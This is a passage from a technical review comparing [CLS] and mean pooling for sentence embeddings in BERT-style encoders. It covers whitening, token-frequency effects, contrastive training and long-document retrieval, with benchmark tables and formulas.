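The first term rewards vectors close to the centre of the cloud. The second measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space, and it prevents the network from moving every sentence to the centre. Every step in the network is reversible. For example, one kind of step leaves half of the numbers unchanged and adds an amount computed from them to the other half. A later step could subtract that amount. The network therefore loses no information, so any gain must come from rearranging what the vectors already contain.

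Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, replaced the network with a standard linear method called whitening. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean vector μ of all the sentence embeddings.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, and factor it as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are directions in which the embeddings vary independently, and Λ lists the variance along each.
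3. Rotate every vector to these directions and divide by the standard deviation along each:

z = (u − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

Suppose each embedding has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 5 and 1. After step 1, two sentences have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), with a cosine similarity of 24/26, or 0.92. Whitening gives both numbers equal weight, turning the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

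The table compares the two methods on the mean of BERT's first and last layers. Results labeled "inference" come from fitting the method to sentences from two inference datasets, and those labeled "target" come from fitting it to the STS dataset's own sentences, without the ratings. The last row keeps only the 256 directions with the largest variance.

| Treatment | Fitted to | STSb | SICK-R | Average of seven |
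|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.04 | 63.75 | 63.69 |
| BERT-flow | Inference | 58.56 | 65.44 | 65.38 |
| BERT-flow | Target | 70.72 | 63.11 | 69.57 |
| Whitening | Inference | 68.19 | 63.60 | 67.63 |
| Whitening | Target | 71.34 | 60.60 | 69.21 |
| Whitening, 256 directions | Target | 71.43 | 62.20 | 69.91 |

(Li and colleagues describe their baseline as the average of the last two layers. Su Jianlin, who is also the first author of the whitening paper, found that it was really the first and last. Huang and colleagues' score of 59.05 on STSb for layers 1 and 12 supports the correction.)

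Both methods gain about 6 points when fitted to the target sentences, so most of the information for a better score was already in the vectors. Whitening only shifts, rotates and stretches the space, so it can't fill in holes. Since it does as well as BERT-flow, the holes probably matter little. *TSDAE* (2021), a later study of sentence embeddings, re-implemented BERT-flow and reports that its version reproduced the original scores. The gain may not hold for other similarity measures, though. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius cite a comparison in which BERT-flow did worse than BERT's plain mean when Euclidean distance replaced cosine.

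Outlier dimensions explain only part of the gain. Li and colleagues tested a simpler treatment on STSb that shifts and rescales each of the 768 numbers separately so that all have the same spread, which removes the influence of any unusually large number. This raised the score for the last-layer mean from 47.29 to 55.46. Removing the ten directions with the most variation gave 60.40, combining the two treatments gave 63.51, and BERT-flow reached 65.62. More than half of BERT-flow's gain therefore came from correcting directions that involve many numbers at once.

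Huang and colleagues whitened the averages of 24 encoders. The original scores ranged from 29.26 for LayoutLM, a document encoder, to 71.56 for LaBSE. After whitening, they ranged from 62.17 to 71.71, and LaBSE gained almost nothing. Encoders with very different pretraining thus ended up with similar scores. Perhaps whitening brings out something they all share, such as the identity of the words. Whitening generally improved scores, but on SICK-R it lowered them for 15 of the 24 encoders.

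### Whether [CLS] gains as much from whitening

If distorted distances explain why [CLS] scores lower than the mean, whitening should help [CLS] more and close the gap. The English studies whitened only averages, so they can't show whether this happens, but Su Jianlin also whitened [CLS]. The table below gives those results for the Chinese BERT-base. Each cell lists the score without whitening, with whitening, and with whitening reduced to 256 directions. ATEC and BQ contain questions from finance and banking, and LCQMC contains general questions.

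| Dataset | [CLS] | Last-layer mean |
|---|---|---|
| STSb | 34.65 / 61.19 / 60.07 | 57.48 / 63.97 / 68.27 |
| LCQMC | 41.71 / 48.92 / 49.18 | 59.22 / 60.12 / 62.00 |
| ATEC | 16.59 / 20.61 / 25.58 | 20.79 / 18.27 / 28.98 |
| BQ | 29.35 / 25.76 / 34.66 | 33.08 / 22.58 / 38.62 |
| PAWS-X | 15.15 / 17.03 / 15.98 | 16.68 / 18.37 / 17.38 |

On STSb, whitening adds 26.5 points to [CLS] and 6.5 to the mean, which reduces the gap between them from 23 points to 3. Even the pooler output rises from 21.66 to 60.75. The [CLS] vector therefore already contains much of the information needed for a good STSb score, but distances between the unwhitened vectors don't reflect it well.

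The 3-point gap somewhat understates the mean's advantage over [CLS], because full whitening isn't the best treatment for the mean. It stretches every direction to the same spread, including those where the embeddings hardly vary, which may contain mostly noise. Keeping only 256 directions discards these and leaves an 8-point gap on STSb. On LCQMC, whitening closes only about a third of the original 17.5-point gap. With 256 directions, the mean remains ahead on all five datasets.

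Distorted distances account for most of the gap on STSb and a smaller part of the gap on LCQMC, at least in this encoder. The Chinese NEZHA shows a similar change on STSb, where [CLS] rises from 35.84 to 60.84 and the mean from 60.35 to 68.57. Repeating the test on the original English BERT would be useful.

### Token frequency instead of anisotropy

Jiang and colleagues agree that something distorts the distances but doubt that it is anisotropy. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between pairs of sentences from a set of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, and compared it with the STS score.

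| Encoder | Static embeddings: STS score | Static embeddings: average cosine | Last layer: STS score | Last layer: average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 56.02 | 0.825 | 52.57 | 0.487 |
| BERT, cased | 56.65 | 0.576 | 56.93 | 0.751 |
| RoBERTa | 55.88 | 0.569 | 53.49 | 0.955 |

Anisotropy and scores are not clearly related. In uncased BERT, the last layer is much less anisotropic than the static embeddings but scores lower. Jiang and colleagues instead blame layers that add little to an average of token vectors, and static embeddings whose positions depend on irrelevant properties of the tokens. These properties are mainly frequency, but also capitalization and whether a token begins or continues a word.

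To test this, they left certain tokens out of the average of static embeddings. Leaving out the 36 most frequent tokens raised the score for uncased BERT from 56.02 to 59.65, and leaving out word fragments and punctuation as well raised it to 63.10. For RoBERTa, the same steps plus removing capital letters raised the score from 55.88 to 67.64, which is higher than the scores they list for BERT-flow (66.55) and whitening (66.28) on BERT. RoBERTa's static token vectors are also almost isotropic, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 between tokens, so anisotropy among them can't have caused its low initial score. *Ditto* (2023) compares BERT with Sentence-BERT and reaches a related conclusion, that good sentence embeddings depend on how the model combines the informative words.

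Jiang and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. BERT uses the same table of vectors to look up input tokens and to score candidates for a hidden word, and scoring favours vectors that reflect how common each word is. They pretrained one model with a shared table and one with separate tables. The model with separate tables had a weaker bias, and its static embeddings scored 49.41, compared with 45.68 for the model with a shared table.

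The token-removal test uses a list of 36 "frequent" tokens that seems to be fitted to the benchmark. The list includes "woman", "dog", "playing" and "white", which are common in the image captions that make up part of the STS data but not especially common in English. Removing the same tokens from other texts would discard words that matter.

The argument against anisotropy also depends on how anisotropy is measured. The average cosine mostly reflects what all the vectors have in common, and a shared component doesn't by itself change how cosine ranks the pairs. Whitening also corrects for embeddings varying far more in some directions than in others. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found the dominant directions in word vectors were closely related to word frequency. If the same is true of BERT, whitening works largely by shrinking the directions that reflect frequency, and the two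 accounts describe the same distortion. Jiang and colleagues' results rule out the average cosine as a guide to quality, but they don't rule out unequal variation as a cause of the low scores.

Their experiments also say little about [CLS], which frequent words can affect only through attention.

### Noise in single token vectors

The last explanation is statistical. Suppose that each token vector hᵢ consists of a part s that reflects the whole sentence and a part eᵢ that is peculiar to the token:

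hᵢ = s + eᵢ

Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a component s, shared across the sentence, and noise specific to that token. If the noise is independent across tokens and has variance σ², averaging over n tokens reduces its variance to σ²/n and leaves s unchanged. In a sentence of 12 tokens, averaging would remove about 92% of the noise variance. [CLS] is a single vector, so all of its noise would remain.

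Token vectors from one sentence are unlikely to be independent, however, because attention mixes the same content into all of them. If every two peculiar parts have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For 12 tokens, this variance is 8% of σ² if ρ is 0, 54% if ρ is 0.5, and 91% if ρ is 0.9. It never falls below ρσ², however long the sentence is. ρ is also hard to measure in practice, since token vectors may be similar because they share much of s or because they share errors.

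The explanation predicts that averaging any group of token vectors should work better than using one, and that averaging more tokens should work better than averaging fewer. One test would be to average 1, 2, 4 or 8 randomly chosen token vectors and see whether the STS score rises as the formula predicts. None of the studies discussed here includes this test, and their other results don't fit the explanation well. Jiang and colleagues improved the average by leaving tokens out, and their single mask vector beat the mean by 15 points. Huang and colleagues got their best BERT score by averaging layers 1, 2 and 12, and adding more layers lowered it.

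More fundamentally, what this account treats as noise may be useful. The part of a vector specific to "cat" makes two sentences about cats more similar if both contain the word. The results for static and random embeddings suggest that STS scores rely heavily on this part, so averaging probably helps more by including every word than by cancelling what is specific to each.

### What averaging loses

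Averaging a text's token vectors keeps their centre but loses their spread. For example, a text with token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) has the same mean, (1, 0), as a text whose two token vectors are both (1, 0).

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens. For each pair of texts, they rescale the token vectors so that each text's mean has length 1, and compute two distances. The first, d₁, is a quarter of the squared distance between the means. The second, d₂, measures how much the two covariance matrices differ, on the same scale. The loss is then

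(1 − d₁) d₂

which is large if the means are close together but the spreads differ. In the example above, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 0.25, so the loss is 0.25.

Across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the loss averaged 0.396 for pretrained BERT, the highest of any encoder in the study. For three encoders built by training BERT further on text similarity, it was 0.193, 0.029 and 0.018. Most other trained encoders also had a lower loss than the model they started from, but for one based on MiniLM, the loss rose from 0.242 to 0.313.

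The loss is small where the token vectors of each text lie close together. Hara and colleagues prove this for their measure, and find that last-layer vectors are much more concentrated in GTE, whose loss is 0.018, than in BERT. The formula also supports this. Since the means have length 1, the factor 1 − d₁ equals (1 + cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two means. As long as the cosine isn't negative, this factor lies between 0.5 and 1, so better separation of the means can at most halve the loss. The rest of the 22-fold drop from BERT to GTE must come from smaller differences in spread.

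A low value therefore means only that the token vectors had little spread to lose, not that averaging preserves it. Across the 12 models in the study, those with a lower loss tended to score higher on MTEB, a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.678), but training on similarity probably improves both. Averaging beats [CLS] in frozen BERT even though it discards more there than in any other model in the study. Hara and colleagues did not measure [CLS], so it isn't clear whether [CLS] keeps any of the information that averaging loses.

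Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, examined what remains in the average. They approximated each token vector as a sum of a few components from a learned dictionary, and trained the dictionary so that the components also predict each word's part of speech and grammatical role. One component, for example, responds mainly to adjectives before a noun, and another to numbers. The average of the token vectors is then a sum of the same components, each with its average strength. The contribution of component k to the sentence vector s is

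z̄ₖ (dₖ·s)

where z̄ₖ is its average strength and dₖ its direction. A component contributes a lot if it is active in many tokens, or very active in a few, and points the same way as the sentence vector.

In an encoder with 64 components, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the average, and punctuation contributed far less. Among grammatical roles, the main verb or other root of the sentence, subjects and objects contributed most. The average is the same whether a component has strength 0.5 in each of four tokens or strength 2 in a single token, so it preserves the presence of a feature but not its location.

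These figures are totals over all tokens of a class, so nouns may rank high partly because there are many of them. Frequency can't explain why punctuation ranks low, since it is also common. But the encoder, a small MiniLM model, had already been trained on sentence similarity, which may have reduced the weight it gives punctuation. In frozen BERT, Vasileiou and Eberle found that the pair of [SEP] tokens contributed most to the similarity scores of averaged embeddings on STSb. The dominance of nouns and verbs may therefore come from similarity training rather than from averaging.

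### How well the evidence supports each explanation

Word content is the explanation with the broadest support, which comes from several research groups' results on layer averages, static embeddings, random embeddings, edit distances and PAWS-X. These results explain well why the mean gets a reasonable STS score, but only PAWS-X compares the mean with [CLS] on pairs where shared words don't help.

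Distorted distances rank second among the explanations. Whitening both the [CLS] and averaged vectors is the most direct test of the gap, and it removes most of the gap on STSb. However, this evidence comes from Chinese encoders, and the effect is much smaller on LCQMC. The explanation is also incomplete because it leaves open what in pretraining caused the distortion and made it worse for [CLS].

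NSP is a plausible cause, so the training target ranks third rather than last. The contrast between Chinese encoders with and without NSP weights is striking, but other differences between the encoders could explain it. The wording of the template could also explain the mask vector's high score. The noise explanation has the least support, since no experiment isolates noise and several results go against the explanation's simplest predictions.

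The first three explanations may well be parts of one process, in which NSP adds variation to [CLS] that has little to do with meaning, that variation dominates the distances, and the mean is less affected because it also includes every word. Researchers could separate them by comparing [CLS] with the mean in two encoders that differ only in the NSP loss, before and after whitening, on sentence pairs with many and with few shared words.

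## Comparing [CLS] and mean pooling after training for similarity and search

On similarity tests, the [CLS] vector of a frozen BERT scores far below the mean of its token vectors. Training directly on the pooled vectors removes nearly all of this gap. Afterwards, the two usually score within one or two points of each other on sentences and short passages, and [CLS] often scores slightly higher in search. On long texts, the mean usually does better.

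### Sentence-BERT's pooling comparison

Sentence-BERT, the model that Reimers and Gurevych trained for similarity, encodes the two sentences of a pair separately, with the same weights, and pools each into a single vector, u or v. In one version, a classifier uses these vectors to predict whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither:

softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

The last part, |u − v|, is the size of the difference at each position. For u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2), it is (2, 1). Training makes one pass over about a million labelled pairs, which takes less than 20 minutes. After that, the classifier is no longer needed, and the sentence vectors are compared by cosine similarity. In the other version, training adjusts the cosine similarity of u and v to match the human ratings in STSb.

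In both versions, the loss depends on the sentences only through their pooled vectors u and v, so training has to put the relevant information into those vectors, whichever pooling method produces them. The table shows scores on the STSb development set, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Pooling | Trained on inference data | Trained on STS data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.78 | 87.44 |
| [CLS] | 79.80 | 86.62 |
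| Maximum | 79.07 | 69.92 |

With frozen BERT, mean pooling outscored [CLS] by about 30 points on the STSb test set. After training, it led by one point or less. This smaller lead is probably real, since scores for the mean-pooled model trained on STS data varied by only about 0.2 points between seeds.

The classifier's input mattered far more than the choice between [CLS] and the mean. Removing |u − v| lowered the mean-pooled model's score from 80.78 to 66.04. A classifier that gets only u and v can learn to recognise entailment even when the distance between the vectors is a poor measure of similarity. Reimers and Gurevych think that including the difference makes training move similar sentences closer together and dissimilar ones further apart.

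### SimCSE and its extra layer

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) trained the [CLS] vector with a contrastive loss. As in the Quick Thoughts variant, the model picks each text's partner out of a batch by cosine similarity. In the version without labels, the partner is the same sentence encoded a second time, and the two vectors differ only because dropout sets a random 10% of values in parts of the network to zero during training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right partner. The formula for this probability is the same as in Quick Thoughts, except that it divides each cosine similarity by a constant, which controls how strongly the loss penalises close competitors. The version with labels uses inference data, where a sentence's partner is one that it entails and the wrong candidates include one that contradicts it.

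A trained [CLS] vector can be a very good sentence embedding. With BERT-base, SimCSE, which uses [CLS], averaged 76.25 on the seven STS datasets when trained without labels and 81.57 when trained with them. Sentence-BERT, which uses mean pooling and trains on natural language inference data, averaged 74.89.

Gao and colleagues also compared pooling methods on the STSb development set. Some versions pass [CLS] through an extra layer that has the same form as BERT's pooler but starts from random weights instead of those learned through next-sentence prediction (NSP).

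| Sentence vector | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS], no extra layer | 80.9 | 86.2 |
| [CLS], extra layer throughout | 81.7 | 86.2 |
| [CLS], extra layer only in training | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| Mean of first and last layers | 81.2 | 86.1 |

When training uses labels, the choice between [CLS] and mean pooling hardly matters. Without labels, the best method is to train [CLS] with the extra layer and then remove the layer, as the released method does. This is possibly because the loss only requires the layer's output to identify each sentence, so the layer may discard details that the [CLS] vector below it still contains. Mean pooling was tested only without the extra layer. When [CLS] is also trained without it, [CLS] scores 0.3 points below the mean, so its advantage may come from the layer rather than from [CLS] itself.

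The choice of matching pairs in the loss has a much larger effect. Pairing each sentence with the next one in the text, instead of with itself, lowered the score from 82.5 to 67.1. Consecutive sentences usually share a topic but rarely mean the same thing, so a model trained to place their embeddings close together learns a different kind of similarity.

Gao and colleagues' measurements also suggest why training works better than whitening or BERT-flow, which only transform frozen vectors. They measured alignment, which is good when sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors, and uniformity, which is good when the vectors of all sentences spread evenly in every direction. Frozen embeddings had good alignment but poor uniformity. Whitening, BERT-flow and SimCSE trained without labels all improved uniformity, but whitening and BERT-flow made alignment worse, while SimCSE largely preserved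 it.

The choice of pooling also makes little difference outside ordinary language. Candussio, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, trained an encoder to reproduce known similarities between logical formulas. Agreement with the target similarities exceeded 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 with either [CLS] or mean pooling, and [CLS] reached a high score fastest.

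### Condenser and training with few labels

Search systems use much the same training, with a question and a passage in place of two sentences. In *Condenser*, Gao and Callan (2021) argue that BERT needs so much labelled data for this because its attention isn't already structured to collect a text's content in one vector. Citing Clark and colleagues, they describe [CLS] as "dormant" in many middle layers, where other tokens don't attend to it and its own attention resembles that of ordinary tokens. It attends broadly to the text only in the last layer. Fine-tuning then has to change this attention pattern as well as teach the model the task.

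[CLS] evidently takes in information in the middle layers, though perhaps not the kind that search requires, so "dormant" is too strong a description. Jawahar and colleagues' probes for word order improved steadily through these layers. Ordinary tokens collect a lot of context there, and whether they attend to [CLS] is weak evidence of what [CLS] itself collects.

Condenser changes the pretraining so that word prediction depends on [CLS]:

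1. The 12 layers of BERT-base process a text with masked words as usual.
2. A new two-layer head takes the [CLS] vector from layer 12, but the vectors of all other tokens from layer 6.
3. The head predicts the masked words.

The head receives the output of layers 7 to 12 only through [CLS], so masked language modelling (MLM) trains the final [CLS] vector directly, which it doesn't do in ordinary BERT. The head already gets information about individual words and their neighbours from layer 6, so [CLS] can mainly encode the text as a whole. Gao and Callan started from BERT's weights and kept a second MLM loss on layer 12 to prevent the untrained head from damaging those weights. They removed the head after pretraining, which left a model with BERT's architecture.

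The table compares the two models after fine-tuning. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the score is the percentage of questions whose answer appears in the top 20 passages. For MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries, the score for each query is 1/r, where r is the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The table shows the average of these scores, multiplied by 100.

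| Task | BERT, 1,000 examples | Condenser, 1,000 examples | BERT, all examples | Condenser, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSb | 71.4 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions | 66.6 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| TriviaQA | 68.0 | 74.3 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| MS MARCO | 15.6 | 19.2 | 30.9 | 33.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 72 | 73 | 80 | 80 |

Condenser gains about 6 points on the first three tasks with 1,000 examples, and 2 or 3 points with all the data. It gains almost nothing on the Wikipedia task, which involves judging whether sentences come from the same section of an article. Gao and Callan point out that this task closely resembles NSP. BERT's [CLS] vector had already been trained to compare topics, so new pretraining improved it less.

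The results show that pretraining can prepare [CLS] for this use, but they don't show that attention was the obstacle. Condenser had eight more passes over Wikipedia and the book corpus than the BERT it was compared with, and a BERT with the same extra training would have been a fairer baseline. Gao and Callan found that fine-tuning changed how broadly [CLS] attends much more in BERT than in Condenser. This fits their account, but the change in attention could accompany the improvement without causing it.

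Gao and Callan didn't test mean pooling. On the STSb test set, they got 82.5 with BERT's [CLS] vector and 85.6 with Condenser's. Reimers and Gurevych, whose training settings they followed, got 84.67 with an ordinary BERT and mean pooling after training on all the STSb training examples. Mean pooling may therefore provide much of Condenser's benefit without new pretraining, at least when there are several thousand labelled pairs.

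### Short and long texts in newer encoders

Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *LMK > CLS Landmark Pooling for Dense Embeddings*, compared pooling methods in newer encoders that accept much longer texts than BERT. They fine-tuned two English encoders, ModernBERT and gte, on MS MARCO passages. They trained mmBERT, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT, on a mixture of datasets in many languages. All training texts had at most 512 tokens. For each encoder, they used the same data and training settings with every pooling method.

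They also proposed a third method, landmark pooling, which cuts the text into chunks, inserts a [SEP] token after each chunk and averages only the vectors of these inserted tokens. In training, the chunk length varies randomly among 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. With 128-token chunks, a text of 32,768 tokens needs only 256 inserted tokens.

The table gives results with chunks of 128 tokens. Most scores are nDCG@10, which measures how well a system ranks relevant texts among its first ten results, here on a scale from 0 to 100. LongEmbed and MLDR test search over long documents, with up to 32,768 tokens per document in LongEmbed. COIR tests code search, and Multi-EURLEX tests classification of long legal documents by subject.

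| Encoder | Test | [CLS] | Mean | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Short texts | 45.2 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| | MLDR | 24.9 | 28.0 | 32.1 |
| | COIR | 43.5 | 44.1 | 46.8 |
| | LongEmbed | 43.3 | 62.7 | 59.0 |
| gte | Short texts | 45.5 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| | MLDR | 27.3 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| | COIR | 36.6 | 36.6 | 37.5 |
| | LongEmbed | 52.0 | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| mmBERT | Short texts | 57.6 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
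| | MLDR | 24.9 | 17.0 | 38.3 |
| | Multi-EURLEX | 27.5 | 27.5 | 33.2 |
| | LongEmbed | 44.1 | 48.4 | 70.2 |

On short texts, [CLS] beats mean pooling by 0.9 to 1.5 points in all three encoders. It is slightly ahead even on sentence similarity, where it did very badly in frozen BERT. Over nine STS tasks, ModernBERT scored 76.0 with [CLS] and 75.3 with the mean, and gte scored 77.1 with [CLS] and 75.9 with the mean.

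Doshi and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the few tokens that matter. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the agreement across encoders is better evidence than any single one-point difference.

Mean pooling outperforms [CLS] by 4 to 19 points on LongEmbed. On MLDR, it leads in both English encoders but trails by 8 points in mmBERT. French, where [CLS] scored 42.1 and mean pooling 7.9, accounts for about a third of that gap, but [CLS] was ahead in 10 of the 13 languages. Doshi and colleagues offer no specific explanation for the mmBERT result.

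Training on longer texts can reduce the problem. After fine-tuning on whole MS MARCO documents, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, mean pooling's average lead over [CLS] on the long tests shrank from 7.7 points to 1.2 in ModernBERT, but grew from 4.3 to 5.3 in gte. Most of these documents are under 2,000 tokens long, so the training data includes few very long texts.

In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues fine-tuned mmBERT on data that included much longer documents, gradually raising the length limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. With [CLS], the score rose from 31.7 to 49.1 on MLDR, whose training documents were part of the data. It rose from 46.1 to 56.2 on LongEmbed and stayed at about 30 on Multi-EURLEX. [CLS] can thus learn to summarise long documents, but much of the improvement doesn't carry over to other kinds of documents.

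Pretraining aimed at [CLS] helped gte but not ModernBERT. RetroMAE, a method similar to Condenser, has a small decoder reconstruct a masked text using its [CLS] vector. Adding this step before fine-tuning raised gte's average on the long tests from 38.6 to 44.7, above the 42.9 it had reached with mean pooling. ModernBERT's average barely changed, going from 37.2 to 37.1.

### Why [CLS] may favour the beginning of a text

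Doshi and colleagues trace the weakness of [CLS] on long texts to rotary position embeddings, which these newer encoders use. Instead of adding a position vector to the input, a rotary encoder turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates each pair at its own speed. If Rₙ is the rotation for position n, the attention score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

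(Rₘq)ᵀ(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance n − m. [CLS] is at position 0, so its score for the token at position n is

qᵀRₙk

According to Doshi and colleagues, the size of this score falls as n grows. Distant tokens then get less weight after the softmax, and the [CLS] vector mostly reflects the beginning of the text.

The formula alone doesn't guarantee that the score declines with distance, because rotating a vector doesn't shorten it. Suppose q and k are both (1, 0) and the pair turns by 0.01 radians per position. At a distance of n positions, the score is cos(0.01n), which is 1 at n = 0, 0.54 at n = 100 and −1 near n = 314, but 1 again near n = 628. The decline comes from adding many pairs that turn at different speeds. At short distances, most pairs have turned only a little, so their contributions add up. At long distances, they point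 in different directions and partly cancel. This is only a tendency, because it requires q and k to match well before the rotation, and training can produce queries and keys that match better at a distance.

Doshi and colleagues also measured attention in the last layer of mmBERT on documents of more than 8,192 tokens. [CLS] attended most to early tokens, and fine-tuning on longer texts weakened this bias but did not remove it. The landmark tokens showed no such bias, even after training on texts of only 512 tokens.

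Rotary embeddings may not be the only cause. A model fine-tuned on 512-token passages never had to use anything further away, and this alone could make [CLS] concentrate on the beginning of the text. Putting the summary token at the end could separate the two causes, because the token should then favour the last words if rotary decay is responsible. ModernBERT's architecture may add to the problem, since only some of its layers allow a token to attend to the whole text. In the others, [CLS] can attend only to words near the start.

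Mean pooling depends less on these effects. Distance also affects attention between ordinary tokens, but these tokens, like landmarks, are spread over the whole text, so every passage has some close to it.

The rotary argument doesn't apply to the original BERT, which adds a learned vector for each absolute position and has no distance-dependent rotation in its attention scores. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens. In Brunner and colleagues' sentence pairs, its [CLS] vector depended most on tokens near the middle of the input rather than on the first words.

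### What any single vector loses

Long texts are also difficult because they cover more than one subject. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, calculate the effect for a text of k sentences whose vectors all have length 1. If D is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two of the sentences, the average distance between a sentence and the pooled vector is

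1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences, this is about 0.09 if D is 0.2 and 0.26 if D is 0.5. The more the sentences differ, the less the pooled vector resembles any of them. In a test on scientific texts, the embedding model bge-large encoded ten sentences as one text, and the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88.

The calculation treats [CLS] and the mean alike because attention, like mean pooling, produces weighted averages. This is only an approximation for [CLS], since each layer transforms the vectors further after averaging them. The calculation helps explain why long, varied documents are hard for both methods, but not why one does better than the other.

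### Vectors from lightly trained encoders

Training for similarity improves the distances between vectors, but it can make the vectors less useful as input to another model. In *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*, Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025) froze several encoders and used them to turn each sentence into one vector. They then trained a new transformer on sequences of these vectors, instead of word tokens, to put shuffled sentences in order, label the role of each sentence in a scientific abstract, and decide whether a passage of several sentences entails a statement.

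The mean-pooled vectors of ordinary BERT gave better overall results than those of Sentence-BERT and SimCSE. Even the mean of BERT's first layer did better than Sentence-BERT at ordering scientific sentences, although Sentence-BERT did better on everyday stories. Sancheti and colleagues conclude that "less mature" vectors, from encoders with little or no similarity training, adapt more easily to new tasks. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the sentence-ordering comparison of BERT and SimCSE with five other pretraining runs of BERT.

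This makes sense, because similarity training brings sentences with the same meaning together and so can suppress differences in wording or in how a sentence connects to its neighbours. A new transformer, like a probe, doesn't need the distances between embeddings to reflect similarity in meaning. The encoders' performance at ordering scientific sentences correlated at 0.59 with their scores on probes for linguistic properties, but at −0.53 with their scores on the embedding benchmark MTEB. The study covers only seven encoders, so these correlations are rough. The kind of text may also matter, since Sentence-BERT was trained mostly on general text and did worst on scientific texts.

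The finding is about how much similarity training an encoder has had and doesn't favour the mean over [CLS]. In the same study, BERT's raw [CLS] vector outperformed the mean on scientific texts and roughly matched it on general ones. The pooler output did worse than the raw [CLS] vector.

### Choosing a pooling method for a trained model

Current embedding models have no standard pooling method. Doshi and colleagues list Granite Embedding R2, mGTE and Arctic-Embed among those that use [CLS], and E5 and Nomic Embed among those that use the mean. NV-Embed passes the token vectors through an extra attention layer before averaging them.

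Users of a model trained for similarity or search should normally keep the pooling method from its training. If training used [CLS], the loss never acted directly on the other vectors of the last layer, so their average may not be a good embedding. If training used the mean, the loss acted only on the average, so no single vector, including [CLS], had to point in the same direction as the average. For example, the token vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 1) have the mean (1, 1), but neither points in that direction.

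Doshi and colleagues took models trained with [CLS] and, without retraining them, inserted additional [CLS] tokens every 128 tokens and averaged the vectors of all the [CLS] tokens. In ModernBERT, the average score on short texts fell from 45.2 to 31.9, and the MLDR score fell from 24.9 to 5.1. In gte, the short-text average fell less, from 45.5 to 42.5, and the long-text average rose from 38.6 to 42.8.
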